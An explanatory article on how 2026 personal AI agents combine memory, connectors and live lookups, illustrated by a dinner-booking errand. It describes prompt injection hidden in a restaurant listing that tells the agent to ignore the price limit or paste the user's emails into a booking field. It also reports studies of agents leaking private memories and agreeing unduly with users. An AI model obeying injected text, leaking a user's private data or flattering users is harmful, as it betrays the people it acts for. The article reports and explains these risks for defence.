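# Personal AI agents and access to outside services: how they combine private context with live data, and what users must grant

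## The parts of a personal agent and how they handle one request

A personal AI agent (personal agent, for short) is an AI system that keeps information about one user and acts for that user across several services, such as email, a calendar, shops and booking sites. A plain chatbot does neither. It can draft a complaint about a late parcel, but it has no record of which parcel is late, and the user has to send the complaint. Mithun MK, in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act, for example by reading email, filling a cart or booking a table. *Beyond Similarity*, a security study of such systems by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), instead defines them by persistent personalisation, meaning that memories, settings and the history of past actions carry over between sessions and guide the agent alongside the user's current request.

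When Meta launched its agent in September 2026, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* described agents as popular with programmers but not yet widespread. By December, Google, Meta and OpenAI all offered agents to consumers.

Suppose a user types, "Book dinner on Thursday for my sister and me, somewhere we would both like, under 60 pounds a head." The request gives the day, the party size and a price limit, but the agent needs more information to book well. It needs the user's free hours on Thursday, which are in a calendar. It also needs to know the sister's tastes, any allergies and her budget, which may differ from the user's. Those facts may be in an old email or in something the user mentioned months ago. Finally, the agent needs to know which tables are free right now, which only the restaurants or their booking site can tell it, and it needs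 a way to reserve one.

### The parts

The central part of a personal agent is a large language model, which has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text. The model's own knowledge is what it can produce from training alone. By itself, the model has no record of the user from last week and cannot open a mailbox.

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, reads the output and acts on it. When a task requires something from outside, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a function, such as searching a mailbox for a given name. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another call. Because the model can reach services only through the harness, ordinary software can always refuse or pause a request.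 Meta adds a second agent to check requests at this point. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), this "Sentinel" agent runs beside the company's personal agent, Muse, and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet.

Memory is the information about the user that the agent keeps from one session to the next. Designs range from plain notes to databases that the harness searches by similarity of meaning. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, uses a dated text file for each day's notes and one longer text file for facts worth keeping.

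A connector is the software link through which an agent reads from or acts in an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to an agent and calling them. According to Zapier, which sells software for linking apps, Anthropic first developed MCP and uses it for the connectors in its assistant, Claude. Google's rival agent, Gemini Spark, also supports MCP. Since 29 June 2026, its users have been able to add an app of their choice by entering the address of the app's MCP server, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026).

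A connector needs proof that the user has agreed to give it access. OAuth is the standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. In the usual sequence Anthropic describes for Claude, the user picks a connector, goes to the service's own sign-in page, reviews the access Claude requests and approves it. The service then issues an access token, a credential that the connector presents with each later call. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* explains that Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, so the connector can't open a file that the user can't open. A custom connector with a shared credential is an exception, since it can reach whatever that credential can reach. How much of the user's own access the token carries depends on its scopes, the named permissions that the user approved.

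### The dinner request, step by step

Suppose the user has already connected a calendar and a restaurant booking site. The request then passes through the parts roughly as follows.

1. The harness assembles the model's input from the request, the date, the agent's standing instructions, a list of available tools and whatever a search of memory turns up. Say it turns up two notes: the sister is allergic to peanuts, and she enjoyed a Vietnamese restaurant in the spring.
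2. The model's own knowledge covers the general part of the problem, such as which cuisines lean heavily on peanuts. It cannot supply Thursday's free tables.
3. The model produces a tool call for Thursday's calendar. The calendar connector presents its access token, and the service returns the evening's entries, which show that the user is free from seven.
4. A second call goes to the booking site, for a table for two after seven. The site returns names, times, prices and descriptions that the restaurants wrote themselves.
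5. The model discards the places that cost too much or look unsafe for the sister, and settles on one. The harness stops and shows the user an approval prompt with the restaurant, the time and the details that the booking will pass on.
6. The user approves, and the harness sends the booking. The restaurant now has the user's name and telephone number and, if all went well, a note about peanuts. Whether the site lets software book at all is a matter for its terms.
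7. The agent adds the dinner to the calendar and offers to email the sister, which takes permission to send mail. It may also store the restaurant in memory for next time.

The fourth step has a weakness that ordinary booking software lacks. The model receives both the user's request and the restaurants' descriptions as text, so it can mistake part of a description for an instruction. Prompt injection is text in an email, page or tool result that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. A restaurant's listing might contain an instruction to ignore the price limit, or to include the user's recent emails in the "special requests" box. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that such instructions can be hidden from the person and still visible to the agent.

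Steps three and four, as described, also depend on a connector. Without one, many agents fall back on a web browser and click through the site as a person would. Google says its agent, Gemini Spark, can make dinner reservations this way, for example. The choice of browser affects what the agent can reach. A remote browser in the cloud keeps working after the user closes the laptop, but the task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. In the user's own Chrome, the task can often continue without this interruption because Spark has access to every site where the user is already signed in, which is much broader access than a token for one booking site would give.

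### Where the parts run

The model almost always runs on its provider's servers, so the provider receives whatever the harness sends. In most consumer products, the rest of the agent also runs on a company's servers. Muse runs on a virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud. Each user has a separate one, which also stores their data and the credentials for connected services. Muse can use a stored password without passing it to the model. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each of OpenAI's agents, which the company calls dots, also gets its own cloud computer and browser. Most of Claude's connectors are remote services, but Anthropic also supports local connectors, which run on the user's computer inside the Claude desktop app.

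OpenClaw instead runs its harness on a Mac, a Linux machine or a rented server, and keeps the conversation history, memory files and credentials there. According to OpenClaw's documentation, not everything stays local. Each message to a commercial model goes to that model's provider, and a user who talks to the agent over WhatsApp or Telegram leaves a copy of the conversation on that company's servers. Running a model locally avoids sending messages to a model provider, but the chat company still receives the conversation for as long as the user uses its app. In the dinner errand, a self-hosted agent that uses a commercial model stores the note about the sister's peanuts on the user's own disk, but sends it to the model provider when the errand requires it.

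### What each added source gives and costs

Each source the agent can use helps it handle the restaurant booking better. With only the request, it can name restaurants that were open when the model's training ended. With more access, it can find the right time in the calendar, the allergy in memory or mail, and an available table on the booking site. Lance Ulanoff describes a similar benefit in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*. Muse spotted an important message he had missed, drafted a reply, revised it with him and sent it, but only after he had taken what he called a "leap of faith" and opened his inbox to it.

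A user who lets an agent search a mailbox for one message about peanuts also exposes years of unrelated messages. Fortune, writing about Google's version of the idea, pointed to financial data in bank notifications, personal details in correspondence and location histories from photos and maps. It added that an intruder who takes over the account might find information from several services already gathered together. Permission to read exposes private data, and permission to write means the agent can also do damage. The harms that Google lists under prompt injection include an agent posting private information from the user's email on a public website and an agent forwarding the user's Gmail to an outside service. Both require access to a private source and a way to send data out, and the dinner errand gives the agent both.

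An agent's memory can cause errors even when there is no attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested three memory frameworks and OpenClaw for "tool-call drift", in which a true but irrelevant fact about the user, such as impatience or a liking for minimal effort, changes the settings of a tool call in an unrelated and riskier task. The failure rate rose from 5.1% without memory to above 50% with it. The tests were designed to find this failure, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use, but it does show that storing even harmless facts can create risk.

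The central trade-off in designing personal agents is that each source that makes the agent more useful also increases what it can expose or damage. The balance varies a lot between sources. A link to a booking site helps a great deal with the dinner errand and carries little risk. Access to a whole mailbox is hard to justify for the sake of one allergy, since the user could just type "she can't eat peanuts", but it is easier to justify for someone who wants the agent to handle correspondence every day. Permissions can also allow some uses of a source and not others. Meta, for example, lets people decide whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it.

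### Where the agents of 2026 get their context

On 14 January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on the user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. It is off until the user turns it on. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google vice-president Woodward (2026) describes needing his van's number plate at a tyre shop. Gemini read it from a picture in his photo library and helped to identify the van's trim from his email. Woodward calls it a "key differentiator" that the data "already lives at Google", so nobody has to send it elsewhere, and Fortune agreed that others may find this advantage difficult to match. Woodward concedes that Gemini might wrongly infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a parent loves golf, when the parent is only there for a son. It could misjudge a sister's taste in restaurants in the same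 way.

Gemini Spark, the agent itself, builds on this base by using Personal Intelligence, past chats, location and connected apps. Since July 2026 those apps have included OpenTable, a restaurant booking service. *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), Google's announcement for Australia, says that Spark links to Gmail and Docs with "zero setup required". According to the help page, however, the user must first have connected Google Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail, Calendar and Docs, to Gemini. Google already stores the user's mail, so this consent changes only what Google does with it.

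Meta holds a different kind of record about its users, from Instagram and Facebook. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported on the September launch of Muse, which can learn about its user from those services and from conversation. In Meta's own example, which is close to the dinner errand, Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations. To read the user's mail, however, Meta often has to ask for access to a competitor's service. Oman Observer lists Gmail and OpenTable among the outside apps that a user can link.

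OpenAI and Anthropic start with what people have typed into ChatGPT and Claude, and must ask users for access to nearly everything else. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented dots as "always-on agents" on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, they begin with the context in ChatGPT's memory. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT can reach a Google account only after the user authorises it, and then only content that the account can access. A connected app may also receive relevant parts of the conversation and, where permitted, relevant memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Anthropic says Claude's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar can search and send email and manage the calendar, and the user can switch each connector on or off for a single conversation.

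OpenClaw has no parent company with a store of user data. Mithun MK reports that its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026 and that the project moved to a foundation. The agent's context is whatever its owner tells it, puts on the machine or connects to it. One owner in Bengaluru has it summarise the previous day's important emails and is building a module to track the expiry dates of his groceries.

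Users in the UK have fewer agents to choose from. Meta started in the United States, and Spark is not available in the UK, according to an undated Google help page. OpenAI extended dots to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area on 2 December 2026, according to its announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

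## What the model can and cannot answer from its own knowledge

The dinner errand needs three kinds of fact. Stable public facts, such as that satay sauce contains peanuts or that Riesling is a white grape, rarely change, and many people have written about them. Changing public facts are open to anyone who checks, but they go out of date. A restaurant's opening hours may stay the same for a year and its prices for a season, while a free table may last only a few minutes. Private facts about the user, such as the sister's allergy or Thursday's appointments, are in accounts, notes and people's heads. The model can learn only the stable public facts from training with any reliability, and it has gaps even there.

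### What training leaves out

A developer trains a model on text from before a certain date, the training cutoff. The model's own knowledge then stays the same until the developer trains a new version. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for all four of its current Claude models, so by December they are about half a year behind. If a restaurant changed its closing day in August, their training data does not include the change, and no cutoff could be recent enough to cover which tables are free tonight.

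A model's knowledge can fade over several months, so a single cutoff date is only approximate. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 runs to July 2025, but the model's knowledge is reliable only to February. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested such dates by asking models, without search, multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each fact became public. Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on facts from January 2025 and 27.2% on facts from February, when guessing would give 25%. The newer Haiku 5.5's score declined gradually on facts from October 2025 onward and levelled out at June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an official cutoff in February 2026, but its score did not reach its floor until facts from June.

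In a second test, the models had to state American companies' quarterly earnings per share from memory. Sol was right 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to fade, and 31% of the time for results published after the floor. An older model's scores on the same questions, used as a control, explain only a small part of that drop. Models probably know less about a neighbourhood restaurant's opening hours at any date, because these get almost no press coverage, while large companies' earnings get a lot.

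Models are also unreliable sources for their own knowledge cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared three cutoff dates for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. OpenAI declared July 2024, the benchmark's questions indicated September 2023, and the model gave September 2021. The model declined to answer 5.9% of questions about events before the benchmark's date and 32.2% of questions about later events, so it still answered most of the later ones.

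Models are also unreliable at recalling facts from well before their training cutoff. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, checking whether each model could complete a fact in its original passage and whether it could also answer ordinary questions about it. By the passage test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. The models had stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but their recall of the obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall on hard professional questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy is 68%, by Claude Fable 5.1.

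Private facts are missing for a simpler reason: hardly anyone published them. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) explains that even when people do appear in the training data, models tend to lump the rarely mentioned ones together, which limits their ability to reconstruct unique details. However, *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in a widely used public training dataset, and models can memorise them. An agent still shouldn't rely on an address from training, because the person may have moved or the address may belong to a namesake. It needs to check the user's own records or ask the user.

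### How much a lookup adds

The clearest measurements come from asking the same model the same questions twice, once without search ("closed book") and once with it. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), since updated with runs from August 2026, tested four commercial models this way on 783 simple questions about facts from before their cutoffs. In principle, the models could have answered all of these from memory. Search still raised every model's accuracy, and the smaller models gained most.

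*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, could judge the accuracy of claims about facts that had changed after its training cutoff, such as footballers' clubs, company officers and warnings on drug labels. Without search, it did little better than chance. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions, many of which require a model to combine information from several pages. Search helped all 13 models tested, but even with it, the best model got about three in ten questions wrong.

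| Test | Model | Closed book | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from before the cutoff (Kale) | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% |
| | GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% |
| Claims about facts that changed after the cutoff (Walters and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 97.5% |
| Harder questions on fast-changing facts (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
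| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |

The rows are not comparable across tests. For instance, Luna's scores leave out the claims it declined to judge, and a yes-or-no verdict is easier to guess correctly than a name.

### How the model decides, and the two ways it goes wrong

In most agents, the model either calls a tool or answers directly, with no separate component making that choice. Its training and instructions affect which is more likely. Kale suggests that the main cues for a lookup are uncertainty about the answer and signs that the question concerns something recent, such as the word "currently".

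The model can answer from memory when it needed to check (a missed lookup), or call an outside service when its own answer would have been right (a needless lookup).

Kale measured how often four models failed to search when they needed to, using 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training cutoffs, such as who now holds a particular post. Sonnet 4.6 failed to search on about 6% of them and GPT-5-mini on 12.5%, with the other two models in between. Every answer given without a search was wrong. These rates are fairly low, but a user who asks an agent about opening hours several times a week would soon notice if it skipped one search in ten.

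Needless lookups were much more common. Of the 783 older facts, GPT-5-mini searched for 607, including 244 it had answered correctly in the closed-book run. Haiku 4.5 searched for 681, including 243 it had answered correctly. In hindsight, then, 40% of the questions GPT-5-mini searched and 36% of those Haiku 4.5 searched needed no search. Confirming an uncertain answer does have some value, but searching also turned 26 of GPT-5-mini's right answers and 33 of Haiku 4.5's into wrong ones.

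A model can search about as often as it should and still search for the wrong things. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe 500 people, places, products and other entities from real chat logs, and measured the share of correct claims in each description. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose for itself, searching for 32% of the entities. Picking the better answer for each entity, with or without search, would have scored 0.94 while searching for only 39%. That score can't be achieved in practice because it requires seeing both answers first, but it shows how much the choice matters. Other models hardly chose at all. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched and scored 0.70, when searching every time would have given it 0.83, and Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, searched every time.

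Part of the problem is that models fail to act on information they already have. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained a simple classifier to predict whether a task required a tool from six open models' internal activity just before they answered. It scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own tool use distinguished the two cases much less well. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced the calls, but also removed some that hard tasks needed. Steering each model with the classifier's prediction worked better, cutting calls by 38% while reducing accuracy by 1.7%. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which someone who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

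The harness can also require a search instead of leaving that choice to the model. In one comparison, Kale's software ran a Google search for every question about a recent change and gave the model a summary of the top two results. Accuracy rose to 85–91%, from 61–71% with the models' built-in search. The two set-ups used different search systems, so the gain can't all be attributed to searching every time. Still, it makes sense for the harness to require a lookup for facts that always go stale, such as hours, prices and free tables.

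### When a lookup is worth making

Wu and colleagues break the choice into whether the model needs help, whether the tool would improve the answer, and whether the improvement justifies the cost. A personal agent has a further cost to count, because a query tells someone else what the user is doing. A simple rule puts these together. Look something up when

p × L > c + d

Here p is the chance that the unaided answer is wrong, L is the loss from that error, c is the price and delay of the call, and d is the harm from what the query discloses. L, c and d must share a unit. The table applies the rule to two questions from the dinner, using numbers invented for illustration.

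| Question | p | L | p × L | c + d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the restaurant open on Thursday? | 0.2 | £30 | £6.00 | £0.15 | Look it up |
| Which cuisine goes with this wine? | 0.3 | £0.20 | £0.06 | £0.15 | Answer from memory |

L is £30 because two people waste a taxi fare and an evening if the restaurant turns out to be closed. Kale put the search fee at about one US cent per question, and a few seconds' wait brings c to perhaps 5p. The remaining 10p is for telling a search company where the user may be on Thursday. With these figures, a lookup is worthwhile unless the model has less than a 0.5% chance of being wrong about the hours.

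A search isn't worthwhile for the wine question, even though the model is more likely to get it wrong, because a mediocre pairing does little harm. *SommBench* (Brach, Bedej and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on sommelier knowledge. The best answered up to 97% of wine theory questions correctly, but when the models judged whether a wine suited a dish, the best correlation with the sommelier's verdicts was only 0.39, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One sommelier supplied all the verdicts, so some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste. If the user were planning a meal around an expensive bottle, L would be higher and a search could be worthwhile.

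For the sister's allergy, L is so large that the agent should check the menu even if the model is fairly confident about the dish. The agent can keep d low by asking the restaurant's site for the ingredients without mentioning who is allergic.

The hard part is estimating p. The kind of fact gives a first guess: p is close to 1 for free tables and most private facts, and low for well-known, stable facts. The model's stated confidence can refine that guess, but the harness should ask for it before offering the search tool. In Kale's tests, the models' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well without search. With search, the models became overconfident, which widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 10 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5-mini.

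Answering from memory makes sense whenever the rule allows it, because it is faster, sends no query to a third party, and needs no grant from the user. It also keeps outside text, and any instructions hidden in it, out of the model's input. When GPT-5-mini chose not to search for one of the older facts, it was right 94.3% of the time. More reasoning can also replace some searches. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. The extra reasoning takes time but discloses nothing to a search company.

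Searching can do harm when the web doesn't contain the answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine mostly older models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Search also doubled the computation used per correct response. The models did worst on questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. The dinner request also lacks a necessary detail if the agent has no record of the sister's tastes. Restaurant reviews won't reveal "somewhere we would both like", so the agent should ask the user.

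### Why a lookup can still give a wrong answer

The rule above holds only if a lookup always produces the right answer. If the answer is still wrong with probability q after the lookup, the saving falls to (p − q) × L. For the restaurant's hours, a q of 0.05 would reduce the saving from £6.00 to £4.50, which still justifies the search. For other questions, q can be large enough that the search is no longer justified.

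Sometimes the model finds the right source but doesn't read it. In one of Walters and colleagues' tests, dated 8 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had to judge the claim that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. Using its normal web search, Luna relied only on snippets (the short extracts shown in search results) in 53.6% of cases.

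The researchers then gave Luna and six open-model set-ups identical saved search results. Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Harder questions might explain some of that gap, but a further test suggests that reading the page matters. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was already in its input. Qwen3 8B, a smaller model from Alibaba, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its input. In similar failures, its internal activity favoured the new club at first, then shifted in the final layers to the old club from its training.

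Sources also contradict one another. Hu and colleagues re-ran questions that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed, first with only the pages that contained the answer and then with the other search results added back. The most common problem was that the models could answer from the right pages alone but went wrong when conflicting pages were added. On *SealQA*, a set of questions for which web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results, the best of the 13 models scored only 56.2%.

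Kale's manual review of failed searches found that badly worded queries and poor sources caused most of the errors, while misuse of good evidence caused 7–16% of them on recent facts. The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the difference from Hu's results. Kale chose facts that should take only one or two ordinary searches to find, so a model needed to do little more once it had found a good page. Checking a restaurant's hours is closer to Kale's questions, while finding a place that is open, affordable and safe for the sister is closer to Hu's.

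The newest page can still give the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues built tests in which newer pages answered a slightly different question, or in which an unreliable site had republished an old claim under a new date. A restaurant search can go wrong in the same way if last week's post gives the hours of another branch or a directory has copied last year's menu. To find Thursday's hours, an agent should open the restaurant's own page and check the branch and the date. To find a free table, it should query the booking system.

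## How the agent stores and recalls facts about its user

If the agent keeps a note that the user's sister is allergic to peanuts, the user doesn't have to repeat it before every dinner. But the note can go out of date, turn up in the wrong task, or remain stored after the user tries to delete it.

### The life of a stored fact

Suppose that in March the user typed, "Find me a satay recipe without peanuts, my sister's allergic." Although the user did not ask the agent to remember anything, the model, or a second model that reads the conversation afterwards, may pick out the part that could be useful later and turn it into a short statement: "User's sister is allergic to peanuts." This step is called extraction.

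ChatGPT seems to create most of its memories without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from the chat records of 80 users, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". The examples they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 users who had any entries wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests, though probably too few to change the overall result.

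OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details unless the user asked. But 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. Both figures are rough because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time.

Extraction can also distort what the user wrote. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as restating or paraphrasing the user, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and the agent stored "User likes Nirvana." A similar error could turn the satay request into "User is allergic to peanuts" when someone else has the allergy.

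After extraction, the harness saves the statement, ideally with its date and a link to the original conversation. Many systems also store an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. When the dinner request arrives months later, the harness retrieves the notes that look relevant, including the one about the allergy, and copies their text into the model's input alongside the request.

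Some facts need updating. If the user mentions in June that their sister now avoids sesame as well, the system can rewrite the old note or add a second one. Rewriting may lose details, while adding a note requires the harness to find both notes and the model to combine them. *MemOps* (2026) tests operations like these individually, instead of checking only the final answer.

A fact is hard to delete because it can be stored in the original conversation, the extracted note, the note's embedding, a summary that mentions it, and the provider's backups. Yang and Iqbal (2026) point out in *PROMPTPET* that providers may also keep data for human review or safety checks after the user deletes it. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) argue in *HEAMS* that the memory system should be responsible for honouring deletions, rather than each agent that uses it. Stored information outlasts any single agent,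 and a user may let several agents share one memory, including some that the user cannot inspect.

### Memory designs and how well they recall

Designs differ in how much they process a conversation before storing it, and in how they find it again.

| Design | How it keeps the allergy | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of facts | One line in a list | Easy to read and correct | Details drop out |
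| Searchable chat history | The March conversation, word for word | Loses nothing through extraction | Also keeps every unrelated remark |
| Text files loaded at each session | One line in a notes file | The user can edit it directly | The whole file uses up space in the model's input |
| Vector index | A note or passage with its embedding | Finds different wording, such as "can't eat nuts" | Similar text may be irrelevant |
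| Graph | Linked entries for the sister and the allergy | Can follow links between people and facts | Costly to build, and a wrong link can mislead |

Products often combine these methods. ChatGPT uses stored facts and past conversations. OpenClaw loads its file of lasting facts and the notes from today and yesterday into every private chat, and can search older notes through a vector index. Before the harness shortens a long conversation to save space, it prompts the model to write down anything worth keeping. According to *OpenClaw Memory System Research*, the plain text files are the authoritative record, so a user can correct the allergy entry in a text editor. The drawback is that OpenClaw sends the file of lasting facts to the model even when the task, such as handling an invoice, doesn't require them.

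More elaborate memory designs do not reliably recall more. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, compared a simple search of the original chats with six systems that extract, summarise or link facts. On LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, the best chat search answered 78.0% correctly and the best of the six systems 64.0%. The scores were much closer on a second benchmark, BEAM-100K, at 56.2% and 53.9%. The chat search also depended heavily on its embedding model, and with an older one it scored 63.2% on LongMemEval-S, slightly below the best extraction system.

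The researchers then bypassed retrieval to see what each system had kept. Some systems had lost the necessary facts during extraction, while others had kept them but failed to find them. Building the memory could take hours per conversation. Extraction helped in some cases, particularly when the model could receive only a little text. But on questions about facts that had changed, the best chat search scored 88.9%, compared with 79.2% for the best extraction system. For the sister's allergies, keeping the original messages might be safer than relying on a rewritten note.

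Another option is to give the model the whole history, but how well this works depends on the model. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a fairly small model from Alibaba scored only 22.2% this way. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports 66.6% on LongMemEval for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the full history, compared with 65.6% for the best memory system tested and 59.4% for Mem0, a widely used one. Vendors' own scores are often higher. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists three scores that SuperMemory reports for its own product, from 81.6% to 85.2% depending on which model writes the answers. Each vendor uses its own method, so these scores are a poor basis for choosing between products.

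For small models that run on the user's device, the choice of memory system can affect recall more than the size of the model. In *MEMARENA*, Zhang and Ma (2026) simulated 15 days of conversation among 50 people and tested what each person's assistant could recall. Replacing one memory system with another raised accuracy by more than 21 percentage points, while moving to a model four times as large raised it by at most 4.4 points.

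### How a search retrieves the wrong memory

A vector index usually ranks memories by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

S(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

Here q is the embedding of the request and m is the embedding of a stored memory. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results gives q · m. ‖q‖ and ‖m‖ are the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The harness passes the k highest-scoring memories to the model.

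Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none has a simple meaning. Suppose an embedding had only three, which measured how much a text concerns meals, the user's sister and health. The request "Book dinner for my sister and me" might then have the embedding (1, 1, 0).

| Stored memory | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "My sister told me over dinner that her marriage is ending" | (2, 3, 0) | 0.98 |
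| "My sister's dinner plates are in my cupboard" | (2, 1, 0) | 0.95 |
| "My sister is allergic to peanuts" | (1, 2, 2) | 0.71 |

The allergy's score is (1×1 + 1×2 + 0×2) / (√2 × 3), or about 0.71. If k is 2, the model receives the facts about the marriage and the plates but not the one about the allergy. The agent can do better by searching for what it needs. A query about foods the sister can't eat might be (1, 1, 1), which raises the allergy's score to 0.96 and lowers the other two to 0.80 and 0.77. Because k is still 2, the model also receives the fact about the marriage.

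The plates are irrelevant but harmless. The marriage could cause real trouble if the model mentioned it in the booking. Contextual integrity is the view that sharing information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. The sister would probably be happy for a restaurant to learn about her allergy, but not about something she told the user in confidence.

The CIMemories benchmark tests whether models reveal personal attributes that are inappropriate for a task. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it uses invented users with more than 100 attributes each and tasks such as applying for a bank loan. For each task, labels mark which attributes are necessary, such as income, and which are inappropriate, such as medical history. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models revealed inappropriate attributes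 at rates of up to 69%.

An agent can also appear to protect private information only because its search failed to find it. Zhang and Ma tested whether an assistant would withhold one person's information from another who had no right to it. When they supplied exactly the conversations that contained the protected fact, the assistants often leaked it. With ordinary memory search, the assistants mostly failed to find the fact, so better recall could make them leak more.

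Zhang and colleagues propose checking both whether a memory resembles the request and whether it suits the task. Their add-on, MemGate, works between the memory search and the model. For each candidate memory, a small neural network compares the embedding of the request with that of the memory and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the memory's embedding. MemGate multiplies each dimension by its number to shrink those that make an unsuitable memory look relevant. It then recalculates the cosine scores and ranks the candidates again. The researchers trained the network on 1,640 synthetic examples, each pairing a request with one suitable memory and one unsuitable memory.

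They tested it on several memory systems and models. The results for OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini were as follows.

| Measure | No memory | Memory | Memory with MemGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from one part of life affect an unrelated task | – | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Undue agreement with the user's beliefs | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| Irrelevant traits change a tool call | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Recall score on the LoCoMo benchmark (higher is better) | – | 38.9 | 40.8 |
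| Median search time | – | 1.47 s | 1.59 s |

MemGate greatly reduced leakage between parts of the user's life and added little delay. It was much less effective at reducing undue agreement with the user, which the model also shows without memory. Without MemGate, leakage varied enormously between models, and facts in OpenClaw's memory affected unrelated tasks in 2.0% of tests for GPT-5.1 and 79.5% for Qwen-3-8B, a small open model.

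The detailed results also weaken the paper's headline claim about tool calls. The introduction gives a failure rate of 5.1% without memory, but the six models in the detailed results average 38.6% without memory and 61–76% with it. Memory therefore made an existing problem considerably worse. MemGate's published selection rule also has no minimum score, so k memories can still reach the model when none is suitable. *PersistBench* (2026), whose tests Zhang and colleagues used, suggests that the agent could also ask the user when it is unclear whether a memory is relevant.

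Goel and colleagues found that memory systems with strong recall could still score poorly on privacy, security and user control. Rules that restricted recall reduced inappropriate disclosure but also made the agent less helpful.

### Keeping a copy or fetching each time

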